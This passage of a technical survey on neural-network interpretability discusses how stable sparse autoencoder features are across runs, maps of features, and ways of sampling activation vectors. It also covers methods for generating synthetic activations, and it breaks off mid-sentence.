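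The theory predicts that a small dictionary's directions should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using 90 million texts. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. More common features were more likely to reappear. Chance cannot explain these matches, since random directions in spaces with over 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

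Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal components shared a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. Dictionary directions therefore depend less on the sample than principal components do, although at least 41% of them had no match in the dictionary trained on the other collection.

Some feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, may come from a sparsity rule that is too strict. Earlier work on Sonnet found that an entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two entries in the next and eleven in the largest, which suggested that larger dictionaries only make features narrower. Peng and colleagues found an entry for words beginning with "a" that became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The drop in accuracy disappeared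 when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active entries per text as the largest ones. They tested embedding models, so the result may not carry over to the layers of a model that writes text.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between runs on Llama 3 8B, and the overlap was also low on a smaller model, Pythia 160M. They trained nine dictionaries of 32,768 entries on the smaller model, using the same data each time. Any two shared about 42% of their entries, and about 35% of the entries in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

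Some of the unmatched entries were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted new examples well, but its closest counterpart in a dictionary from another run had an unrelated meaning. A researcher who trained only that second dictionary would have missed it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a list of the features the model really uses.

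Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that much of this disagreement follows a pattern. They trained 96 dictionaries on the same billion tokens of activations from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares three designs with similar numbers of active entries. (JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each entry.)

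| Design | Active entries per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The average TopK entry reappeared in about 75% of the runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 30% and 42%, because Paulo and Belrose used other models and required the encoder's weights to match as well as the decoder's direction. More training helped, but about 8% of the entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

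Unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The descriptions of unstable entries were more often about spelling or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Removing the unstable entries still did far less damage to the rebuilt vectors and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones.

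The researchers then compared the spaces that the unstable directions span. Suppose the first run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second learns (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so none of the directions match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable directions occupied an effective 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable directions also captured almost as much of the variation in another run's unstable directions as that run's own main dimensions did. Some overlap would occur by chance, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures about 60% of the variation in any set of directions. The small difference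 between using a run's own dimensions and using another run's is therefore better evidence than the overlap itself.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show that a shared subspace can cause instability. They made vectors from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. They acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable entry in a real model has the same cause.

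The way a region is divided into rare features can therefore be partly arbitrary, even when the region itself is not. A researcher relying on a single entry should check that it reappears in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from directions that recurred across runs, and after brief further training these explained nearly as much variation as ordinary dictionaries. This method avoids most unstable entries, but it requires several training runs and may discard rare features that appear in only some of them.

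### Maps of features

A dictionary with thousands of entries is too long to read, so researchers have started to map the features. Each dot on these maps is a single feature instead of a combination of features. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to map 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of dictionaries for its Gemma models, and had a language model name the clusters. They found that many of the features concern programming, which they attribute to the training data.

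A large region on a feature map indicates many dictionary entries, whereas in an atlas it indicates many sampled vectors. Each entry gets one dot, whether it is active on one token in ten or one in a million, so the size of the region for code does not show how much of the sample was code.

The meaning of distance depends on what the layout compares. Templeton and colleagues compared the directions themselves. They found Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, then places such as Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and tourist attractions in other countries farther away. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) compared written descriptions instead. Their program, Concept Explorer, displays 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open language model.

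To make the map, the researchers ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and kept the 16 passages that activated each feature most. GPT5-mini wrote a short description of each feature from these passages, and another model turned each description into a vector. HUMAP, a version of UMAP with several levels of detail, then laid out the vectors. The map first shows a small number of representative features, and a user can open the region around one of them to see more. Using the map, the researchers found a group of punctuation features that included one for dashes and list markers.

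Features with similar descriptions are close together on the map, whether or not they are active on the same tokens. The descriptions of at least six features mention arrows, bullets and other symbols that mark menus or lists, but the map cannot show whether these features respond to the same symbols or have similar directions. Two features that are nearly always active together may be far apart because the language model described them in different words.

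The map can also mislead users about which features are rare. Concept Explorer suggests looking for isolated dots, dots that represent few others, and unusual descriptions. None of these measures how often a feature is active, so a common feature with an odd description could look rare.

Some of the structure may come from the prompt given to the language model, which marked the relevant token in each passage with double angle brackets. Several descriptions mention these brackets as though they were part of the original text. Marcílio-Jr and Eler report a cluster of placeholder markers that includes the same brackets. The cluster might be genuine, since such brackets occur in code, but it could also be a product of the prompt.

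Each description is also based on only the 16 passages that activate the feature most strongly. For a feature that is active in 1 of every 1,000 sentences, that is less than 1% of its 1,700 appearances. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of that feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that the feature activates more weakly on other bridges and monuments, and argued that the strongest activations matter most to the model's behaviour.

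Features can have convincing descriptions even when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and many descriptions of the resulting features still scored well in automatic tests. Most of the features did not reappear between runs. A feature map should therefore include a measure of stability, such as a colour showing how often each entry recurs.

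A map that linked features based on their activations would show how they occur together, which their descriptions alone cannot do. In their largest dictionary for one model, Peng and colleagues used correlations between activations to find 114,762 pairs in which one feature appeared to be a special case of another. One chain led from food to potatoes to hash browns.

### Using features to profile a collection of images

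A dictionary can also summarise the inputs. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained one on the activations that ImageNet images produce in CLIP, a model that compares images with text. They averaged each feature's strength over all the patches in an image, then over all the images in a class, to get a profile of what the photographs in that class contain.

ConceptScope separates features that identify a class from those that only accompany it. It covers the part of the image where a feature is active and measures how much CLIP's score for the class falls, then keeps only that part and measures how much of the score remains. With scores P for the whole image, P₋ without the feature and P₊ with only the feature, the alignment for one image is

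A = ½ × (P/P₋ + P₊/P)

Suppose a photograph of a turtle scores 0.30. If it scores 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell, the shell's alignment A is 1.2. If it scores 0.29 without the beach and 0.12 with only the beach, the beach's alignment is 0.72. Features with unusually high average alignment become "target" concepts, and the rest are "context". A context feature whose strength is at least one standard deviation above the average for that class counts as a "bias".

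The method showed that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles were taken on beaches and only 15% underwater. A classifier trained on these photographs might learn to rely on sand to identify the turtles. An atlas could show that the network has activations for sand, but the profile also shows how closely sand is associated with one class.

The word "bias" can be misleading here because the threshold is relative. Even in a varied collection, some context features will usually be more than one standard deviation above the average. The strengths are also averages, so a feature with a strength of 5 in a tenth of the images gets the same value as one with a strength of 0.5 in all of them. Small objects count for little because they fill few patches.

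The sample used to fit the dictionary also limits the profile. Choi and Lim fitted their dictionary to ImageNet, so it may have no entry for a concept that is common in another collection but almost absent from ImageNet. A profile of that collection would then omit the concept, no matter how many of its images contained it.

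## Random, balanced and diversity-seeking samples compared

Rare concepts can be missing from an atlas or a dictionary, and collecting more vectors is a slow way to include them. A researcher can instead keep the same number of vectors but select them by class label, by thinning crowded regions, or by choosing vectors that lie far apart. These methods can make rare concepts easier to find, but each loses some of what a random sample preserves.

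### Random samples and equal numbers per class

Random sampling gives every vector the same chance of selection, so each region of the activation space makes up, on average, the same share of the sample as of the full collection. A small sample may therefore miss rare patterns.

A class-balanced sample takes the same number of inputs from every class, as Rathore and colleagues did. It preserves frequencies within a class but not between classes. Its main advantage is in comparisons. If a researcher estimates some average for two classes from n₁ and n₂ independent vectors, each with variance v, the difference between the estimates has variance

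v/n₁ + v/n₂

Suppose 1,000 activation vectors are sampled independently from two classes, each with variance v. If 990 come from one class and 10 from the other, the estimated difference between the class means has a variance of 0.101v. With 500 from each class, the variance is 0.004v, about 25 times smaller.

Balancing requires labels, and it changes the frequency only of features that are more common in some labelled classes than in others. Using equal numbers of dog and cat photographs does not make eyes more common relative to fur. A watermark that appears on 1 in 10,000 photographs in every class will still appear on 1 in 10,000 after balancing.

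### Thinning crowded regions

Density thinning needs no labels. *Geometric Sketching Compactly Summarizes the Single-Cell Transcriptomic Landscape* (Hie, Cho and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for single-cell gene data. It covers the data with a grid of equal-sized boxes and draws cells at random from the occupied boxes, giving each box the same weight.

MIT News' *New approach could accelerate efforts to catalog vast numbers of cells* explains the idea with a common type of 1,000 cells and a rare type of 10. If both types are equally varied, they take up about the same space. A random 10% sample would contain about 100 common cells and one rare cell, with a 35% chance of no rare cells. Now suppose each type fills five boxes, with two rare cells in each of the rare type's boxes. If the method draws two cells per box, the sample contains ten cells of each type.

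The researchers applied the method to about 250,000 cells from umbilical cord blood. It separated two rare kinds of macrophage, a type of immune cell, that other sampling methods had left in a single cluster. They then confirmed in laboratory experiments that one of the two, an inflammatory kind, was a real group.

A pattern's share of a thinned sample depends on how varied it is rather than how common it is. If fur takes up three times as many boxes as eyes, it gets about three times as many vectors, even if fur was a thousand times more common in the full collection. Errors also take up boxes, so a few corrupted photographs can supply a noticeable share of the sample.

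Boxes are also hard to use in a layer with 512 neurons. If they are narrow along every axis, nearly all occupied boxes contain a single vector, so choosing boxes at random is the same as choosing vectors at random. Single-cell researchers avoid this by reducing the number of dimensions first. *SKIM*, for example, compares several selection methods after reducing each dataset to 50 principal components. For activations, this could remove a rare pattern before sampling begins, because common patterns largely determine the principal components. *Sphetcher* (Do, Elbassioni and Canzar, 2020) uses spheres instead of boxes and reports a more accurate representation of the original data, but a sphere's radius also has to suit the number of dimensions.

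Another approach scores each vector by how unusual it is. *Benchmarking sketching methods on spatial transcriptomics data* describes the version in Seurat, a widely used program for single-cell data, which computes each cell's statistical leverage. For a vector x and a table X of all the vectors, the leverage is

xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Leverage uses the same matrix as whitening, apart from a constant. In the earlier example of two neurons with typical values of 10 and 1, the vector (10, 2) has a leverage of 5/N, where N is the number of vectors, and (20, 0) has a leverage of 4/N. The first vector is about half as long but has higher leverage because its second value is unusually large for that neuron. Sampling in proportion to leverage would therefore favour vectors that are extreme for their direction over those that are simply long.

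### Farthest-point sampling

Farthest-point sampling starts from one vector and repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from everything already chosen. If S is the set of chosen vectors, the next choice is the x that maximises

min over s in S of ‖x − s‖

For example, suppose 998 points lie within 0.1 of zero on a line, with single points at 5 and 9, and the procedure starts at 0. It chooses 9 next because that point is farthest from 0. It then chooses 5, which is 4 from its nearest chosen point, while every point near zero is at most 0.1 from 0.

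The three chosen points are 0, 9 and 5. The crowd makes up 99.8% of the full collection but only a third of the sample, so the sample's average is 4.67, compared with about 0.01 for the full collection. A random sample of three would include at least one of the points 9 and 5 only 0.6% of the time.

*Hopper* (DeMeo and Berger, 2020) applies this rule to cells. The rule is appealing because it guarantees that the largest distance from any vector to its nearest chosen one is at most twice the smallest that any sample of the same size could achieve. If the procedure has chosen k vectors and the worst-covered vector is at distance r from the nearest of them, these k + 1 vectors are all at least r apart. In any other sample of k vectors, two of the k + 1 must share the same nearest sample vector, and at least one of the two is r/2 or more away from it.

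The guarantee does not ensure that a distant vector is interesting. The first vector the procedure selects may come from a corrupted image or a patch affected by the border. The procedure also requires a lot of computation on large collections. Choosing 100,000 vectors from a million takes about 100 billion distance calculations, even if the program stores each vector's distance to its nearest chosen one.

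The rule favours long vectors as well. The squared distance between two vectors is

‖x − s‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖s‖² − 2(x · s)

If x and s are perpendicular, the distance between them depends only on their lengths. A candidate of length 10 is 10.05 away from a perpendicular vector of length 1, while a candidate of length 1 is only 1.41 away. Two vectors in the same direction, with lengths 10 and 15, are 5 apart. The procedure can therefore select a stronger example of a pattern it already has over a weak example of a new one.

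Scaling every vector to length 1 before selection removes this preference, but may make very short vectors look like the most unusual ones in the collection. Small fluctuations make up much of a very short vector, so its direction can be almost arbitrary.

### Restoring the original frequencies

A researcher who knows how likely each vector was to enter an uneven sample can correct for this. If p(x) is the probability of drawing x from the full collection and q(x) is the probability of drawing it under the sampling scheme, each sampled vector gets the weight

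w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Suppose 99% of a collection is fur and 1% is eyes, and a sample contains 500 vectors of each. Dividing each pattern's share of the collection by its share of the sample gives weights of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for fur and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for eyes. The weighted totals are 990 and 10, which match the collection's proportions. This works only if everything in the collection has a nonzero chance of being selected, because no weight can restore a pattern that the scheme never selects.

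*Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) describes the same correction for autoencoders that save time by reconstructing only a sample of their inputs. The correction weights each term in the loss in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which removes the bias. Sampling still makes the gradient, and therefore training, much noisier.

A common estimate of the price in precision is the effective sample size:

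n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the sample of 500 fur and 500 eye vectors, the effective size is 1,000² / 1,960, or about 510. The 1,000 weighted vectors therefore estimate an average over the whole collection only about as precisely as 510 random ones. If the sample had 100 fur vectors and 900 eye vectors, the weights would be 9.9 and 0.011, and the effective size would fall to 102 because the 100 fur vectors would carry nearly all of the total weight.

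The same sample can give more precise answers about the rare pattern than a random one. Suppose half of the eyes are closed, so that closed eyes make up 0.5% of the collection. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five, and the estimate of their share would typically be off by 45%. With 500 eye vectors, and knowing that eyes make up 1% of the collection, the typical error is about 4.5%.

The weights are easy to find for a sample thinned with boxes, because the program can count the vectors in each box. Farthest-point sampling is harder to correct. Apart from ties, the starting vector determines which vectors it selects, so most vectors have a q of zero. One alternative is to assign every vector in the collection to the nearest selected vector, then weight each selected vector by the number assigned to it. In the example on the line, the points at 0, 5 and 9 would get weights of 998,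 1 and 1, which brings the average back to about 0.01. But a single point then represents the entire crowd, so the weighted sample doesn't show how the crowd varies.

### Random and farthest-point samples for language models

Ghosh and colleagues compared the two methods on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK sparse autoencoders. BatchTopK keeps the highest strengths across a batch of vectors, so some vectors can use more entries than others. The Matryoshka version also trains each nested part of the dictionary to rebuild the vectors on its own.

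Keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of each buffer of fresh activations gave samples of 5, 25 and 50 million vectors, to compare with the 500-million reference. The researchers measured how farthest-point selection changed the average length of the vectors:

| Model | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +28.8% | +22.7% | +18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | +33.8% | +21.4% | +16.4% |
| Pythia-160M | +23.7% | +15.5% | +11.9% |

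Random selection changed the average by at most 0.1%. The bias from diversity-seeking selection was largest in the smallest samples, as expected, because the procedure picks extreme vectors first and has to move into ordinary regions as it selects more. It also shifted the average direction, by about 20 degrees for Gemma at a sample size of 5 million. The researchers had already discarded enormous outliers, so these did not cause the effect.

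The next table gives three test results for one of the Gemma dictionaries, a BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 entries and a target of 80 active entries per token. The reconstruction score is 1 if the network predicts as well with the reconstructed vectors as with the originals, and 0 if it predicts no better than with the vectors set to zero. The description score measures how well a language model's description of an entry predicts its activation on new text. The bias-removal test switches off a few entries and measures whether this removes a misleading correlation while keeping the intended signal.

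| Sample | Reconstruction | Description score | Bias removal | Active entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million, random | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.352 | 80 |
| 5 million, farthest-point | 0.951 | 0.819 | 0.243 | 51 |
| 50 million, random | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.356 | 80 |
| 50 million, farthest-point | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.285 | 58 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.354 | 80 |

The choice of vectors affected reconstruction more than the number of vectors did. Averaged over the Gemma BatchTopK dictionaries, cutting a random sample from 500 million vectors to 5 million lowered reconstruction by 0.007. Switching from random to farthest-point selection at 5 million lowered it by another 0.023. For the ReLU dictionaries, the two drops were 0.005 and 0.020.

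Random selection also did better on two other intervention tests. One checks whether switching off the entries for a class leaves other classes unaffected, and the other checks whether changing one attribute leaves unrelated attributes unchanged. For Gemma, random selection did better on average at every budget in both the ReLU and BatchTopK designs, although several differences were not statistically significant.

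Ghosh and colleagues found that no method was consistently best on absorption, which occurs when specific entries take over some of the cases that a general entry should cover. In their paired tests for Gemma, however, average absorption was lower with random selection than with farthest-point selection in all six comparisons, and three of the differences were significant. These results need some caution because two or three of the 48 such tests across all measures would appear significant by chance.

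Farthest-point selection won 79% of the matched comparisons on description scores, across all models, designs and budgets. The researchers connect this with its preference for long, distinct vectors, which might give clearer examples to describe.

### Sparsity as another explanation

The dictionaries from farthest-point samples also had fewer active entries, usually far fewer. In the example above, the count fell from 80 to 51. BatchTopK learns an activation threshold during training, and a threshold learned from unusually long vectors may be too high for ordinary text. The lower count matters because sparser dictionaries tend to get better description scores. With a random sample of 50 million, the 16,384-entry BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.835 with 80 active entries and 0.778 with 160.

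If the description score changes linearly between 80 and 160 active entries, these two scores give a rough estimate of what a random sample would have scored with as many active entries as the farthest-point dictionary. The table gives this estimate for the Gemma dictionaries trained on 50 million vectors with a target of 160.

| Design and number of entries | Random, as measured | Random, estimated at equal sparsity | Farthest-point |
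|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 16,384 | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| BatchTopK, 65,536 | 0.781 | 0.810 | 0.811 |
| JumpReLU, 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.789 |
| JumpReLU, 65,536 | 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Matryoshka, 16,384 | 0.831 | 0.843 | 0.855 |
| Matryoshka, 65,536 | 0.823 | 0.826 | 0.856 |

The advantage disappears for BatchTopK and JumpReLU but remains for the Matryoshka design, so sparsity probably explains much, though not all, of the 79%. The estimate rests on only two points, so it is not conclusive. A direct test would be to retrain the dictionaries so that both kinds of sample give the same number of active entries on ordinary text.

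Sparsity does not explain the poorer reconstruction with farthest-point sampling. At 5 million, the farthest-point BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.964 with 102 active entries, while the random one scored 0.979 with only 80.

### Matching features across sample sizes

Ghosh and colleagues used Hungarian matching to count the features that a smaller sample shares with the reference. This pairs each entry in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximise the total cosine similarity. Suppose entry A has cosines of 0.80 and 0.72 with reference entries 1 and 2, and entry B has cosines of 0.75 and 0.10. Pairing A with 1 would leave B with 2, for a total of 0.90. The algorithm instead pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.47.

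The researchers matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. An entry has the same counterpart if both matchings choose the same partner for it. It counts as shared only if both cosines also exceed 0.7. The results for BatchTopK were:

| Model | Same counterpart, 5 million | Same counterpart, 50 million | Shared, 5 million | Shared, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 67% | 83% | 2.2% | 28.9% |
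| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 85% | 1.1% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 47% | 69% | 1.7% | 14.9% |

The exact figures depend on the threshold. For Qwen at 50 million, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the shared portion from 18% to 49%. At both thresholds, the shared portion rises steadily with more data.

The high counterpart figures are weaker evidence of shared features than they appear. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, two of which have the same position number in both dictionaries, such as entry 2782 in each. This would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random numbers. If they had started from the same directions, two entries could remain each other's best match without having learned the same feature. The pair numbered 2782 has a mean cosine below 0.2, and its two descriptions differ.

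The theorem mentioned earlier states when the disagreement would vanish. Let D₁ be the table of directions learned from N vectors and D_q the table learned from a random fraction q of them. The distance between the dictionaries, with their entries in the best-matching order, is

d = min over orderings P of ‖D₁ − D_q P‖

For any fixed q above zero, d approaches zero as N grows, provided that four conditions hold:

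1. Both runs use the same design, preparation of the data and loss.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the average loss over the full distribution, for every possible dictionary.
3. Training comes ever closer to the best dictionary for its sample.
4. Only one dictionary is best for the full distribution, apart from the order of its entries.

The theorem also applies only as both samples grow without limit, so it does not predict how similar the dictionaries will be at 5 million vectors. It does not cover farthest-point sampling, which selects vectors by their values and so changes the distribution that the loss averages over. A thinned sample with p/q weights could still meet the second condition if the weights stayed within a fixed limit.

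### Limits of the comparison

Each configuration has only one reference run, trained on 500 million vectors. Without a second such run, we cannot know how many entries two runs on the full data would share, so a shared portion of 29% could be close to the maximum or far below it. If the runs used the same starting values, the maximum for independent runs may be lower.

It is unclear whether Ghosh and colleagues trained for the same number of steps at every budget. They write that they did, but also that they used each selected vector only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million vectors last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the runs with smaller budgets were shorter, some of the difference in shared features comes from less training rather than less varied data.

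Farthest-point selection ran separately on each buffer, so it did not find the most spread-out sample of the entire stream. If each buffer contains one vector of an unusual type, the procedure may select it every time, even after collecting thousands like it from earlier buffers. When the procedure keeps 1% of each buffer, this makes the type 100 times as common in the sample as in the text. A procedure that also compared vectors with those selected from earlier buffers would take only a few of this type, so it might have a smaller bias towards long vectors and give different results.

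All the test scores come from one evaluation suite, SAEBench, and two of its eight tests were available only for Gemma. The reconstruction test favours random selection because it averages over ordinary text. None of the tests counts the rare features in a dictionary, although capturing more of them is the main reason to seek diversity.

### Choosing a sample for a map

Ghosh and colleagues made no maps, so their results apply to an atlas only by inference. The change in vector length would apply most directly, since it is a property of the sample. In a mapper graph that uses length as its lens, more vectors would fall in the upper intervals. In an atlas, the longer vectors would have more influence on the averages. The reconstruction scores are less relevant to maps, which are not meant to rebuild activation vectors.

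Random sampling best shows what is typical because it keeps the original frequencies. This conclusion does not depend on the experiments with sparse autoencoders.

Thinning or farthest-point sampling is better for finding out what exists, but the result may not work well as a map. If every pair of chosen vectors is at least a distance r apart, DBSCAN with a radius below r will treat them all as outliers and leave them out of the graph. In a grid, a cell may contain only one or two of the rare vectors, too few for the cell to get a picture, or it may combine them with dissimilar neighbours. It would be better to make the map from a random sample and show the first few hundred farthest-point choices separately, each with its own image and original photograph. The photographs would help readers recognise errors in the data.

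These images might even be clearer than those for random vectors if longer vectors tend to carry stronger evidence of a concept. Goldberg and colleagues' work on strong activations makes this plausible, but the description scores support it only weakly, because sparsity may account for much of the difference.

To see how two classes differ, it is better to draw equal numbers at random from each. Farthest-point sampling would compare their most extreme examples, which may differ even if the typical ones are alike. Counts in the cells of a balanced map still need reweighting to reflect the original collection. Suppose a cell contains 60 vectors from class A and 40 from class B, but A is 99 times as common in the original collection. Weights of 1.98 for A and 0.02 for B restore the original proportions and give totals of 118.8 and 0.8, so more than 99% of the activations in that cell would come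 from class A. Storing each vector's selection probability makes this conversion possible later and, for vectors of 512 entries, adds only about 0.2% to the size of the sample.

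## Drawing new activations from a fitted model

A sample of activations is a fixed list of vectors, but a researcher can fit a model to the list and draw new vectors from the model. The simplest model is a set of axes, which lets the researcher choose points between and beyond the recorded vectors. A Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, adds a probability for each point. In 2026, Luo and colleagues instead trained a neural network to turn random noise into activation vectors.

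### Points along a fitted axis

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, collected a million activation vectors from InceptionV1 in the same way as for an atlas. They fitted axes to the vectors and made images for points along each axis. With PCA, such a point is

x = m + t × d

where m is the average of the sample, d is the direction of the axis and t is the distance along it. As t increases, the images should show a single property changing, such as the angle of an edge.

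To test this on a case with a known answer, the researchers built an artificial layer of 28 stripe detectors that differed only in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but not angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes whose values vary independently, recovered all three, perhaps because its axes do not have to be at right angles. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds vectors by only adding parts, recovered none. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, ICA found all seven properties the researchers expected from earlier work, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. The researchers judged the matches themselves and acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

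Dey and colleagues also compared two ways of spacing the points along an axis. Suppose the values run from 0 to 10, and 90% of them are at or below 1. Eleven evenly spaced points would include nine above 1. If the points are instead spaced so that equal shares of the sample fall between them, ten of the eleven are at or below 1. They found even spacing more informative, because most activations are close to zero and equal shares gave many nearly identical images. With even spacing, as with farthest-point sampling, the row of images no longer shows how common each value is.

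The follow-up study, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, replaced the synthetic images with patches of photographs whose activation vectors lay closest to each point. *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (Dey, 2021) calls the new method simple and greatly improved. In the user study, 22 participants compared each row of pictures with a shuffled version and chose the one that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer of AlexNet, they did better on average with principal components than with neurons.

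People in the test noticed a progression but did not have to say what was changing. The leading components also cover a wider range of activations than most neurons, so their pictures may differ more from one end to the other, which would make the right order easier to spot.

The study also found that 42 principal components explained 80% of the variation in one layer, while it took 2,782 neurons to explain the same share. PCA finds the components that explain the most variation, so only the size of this gap is informative. In most layers, removing the leading components also damaged AlexNet's accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance, a result that PCA does not guarantee.

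Points on an axis can be far from anything the network produces. If the vectors lie on a ring of radius 1, like the rings Gilboa and Gur-Ari found for shifted digits, an axis through the centre meets the ring at only two points, and the centre is a distance of 1 from every real vector. Showing the nearest photograph patches hides this problem, because some patch is always nearest. Printing each patch's distance beside it would help.

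### Gaussian fits and recombined activations

A fitted model that assigns probabilities can also be used to estimate the probability of an event that never occurred in the sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a language model would rank a given token highest when its input was a random string of a stated type, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the language model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the token.

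The simplest method records a gap for each input, equal to the token's score minus the highest score of any other token. It fits a Gaussian to the gaps and calculates how often the gap would be above zero. If the gaps have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean, which gives a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. But suppose 1 input in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that raises the gap to 1. The true probability is then about 35 times higher than the estimate, even though those inputs barely change the mean or the standard deviation. (In practice, Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula, with constants tuned to the true probabilities.)

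Their second method recombines real activations from just before the output. It splits each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder. This turns n vectors into n² synthetic ones, so 65,536 vectors would give about 4.3 billion. The method chooses the split so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but it assumes they are independent, which is a stronger condition.

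For example, suppose the two parts contribute (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) to a token's score in four equally common cases, and the token wins when the total is at least 7. The contributions are uncorrelated, but no real total exceeds 4. Recombining them independently gives a total of 8 in one case out of 16, so the method would estimate a probability of about 6% for something that never happens. The estimate would be correct if the parts were independent.

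The researchers compared these fits with two methods that search for inputs likely to produce the token and then correct for the search with the weights p/q. Both search methods beat recombination, and recombination beat the Gaussian. The Gaussian was barely better than giving every token the same estimate, which is how the researchers scored ordinary sampling. The results were similar on four types of input not used to develop the methods.

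This suggests that someone who knows which rare pattern to look for should search for real inputs that produce it before relying on a fitted model. A search can also fail, and Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. Treating its outputs as random would still give a good estimate of their probabilities. The experiment covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent, so the ranking may differ for ordinary text.

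### Turning noise into activation vectors

Luo and colleagues wanted a model that would not assume straight axes or a bell curve, so they trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They trained it on a billion activation vectors from the middle layer of two Llama models, collected as those models processed text from FineWeb, a large web dataset.

The training method, flow matching, repeats four steps:

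1. Take a recorded activation vector z₀, rescaled so that the sample has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Draw a vector of random noise ε, and a number t between 0 and 1.
3. Mix the two: z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.
4. Give z_t and t to the network, and train it to predict u = ε − z₀, the change that leads from the activation to the noise.

To generate a new vector, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves to t = 0 in small steps. With û for the network's prediction, the step from t to a smaller value t′ is

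z_t′ = z_t + û × (t′ − t)

For a single number with z₀ = 3, ε = −1 and t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2, and the correct prediction is u = −4. One step back to t = 0 gives 2 + (−4) × (−0.25) = 3, the original value of z₀.

During generation there is no original value to recover, so the network can only predict the average of u over all the activations that fit the current mixture. At t = 1, every activation fits equally well, so a single step would turn any noise into the average activation. Taking too few steps therefore produces vectors that lie between real activations. For example, if half the activations were −1 and half were 1, two equal steps would turn a starting value of 1 into 0.76 and a starting value of 0.2 into about 0.2, even with perfect predictions. With about 20 steps or more, generated vectors for the larger Llama model looked much like real ones on a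 plot of the first two principal components.

The researchers trained four models of different sizes for Llama 1B and one for Llama 8B. The largest model for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as Llama 1B itself. They trained each model on every recorded vector once, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on a single A100 GPU.

For Llama 1B, the training loss followed the formula

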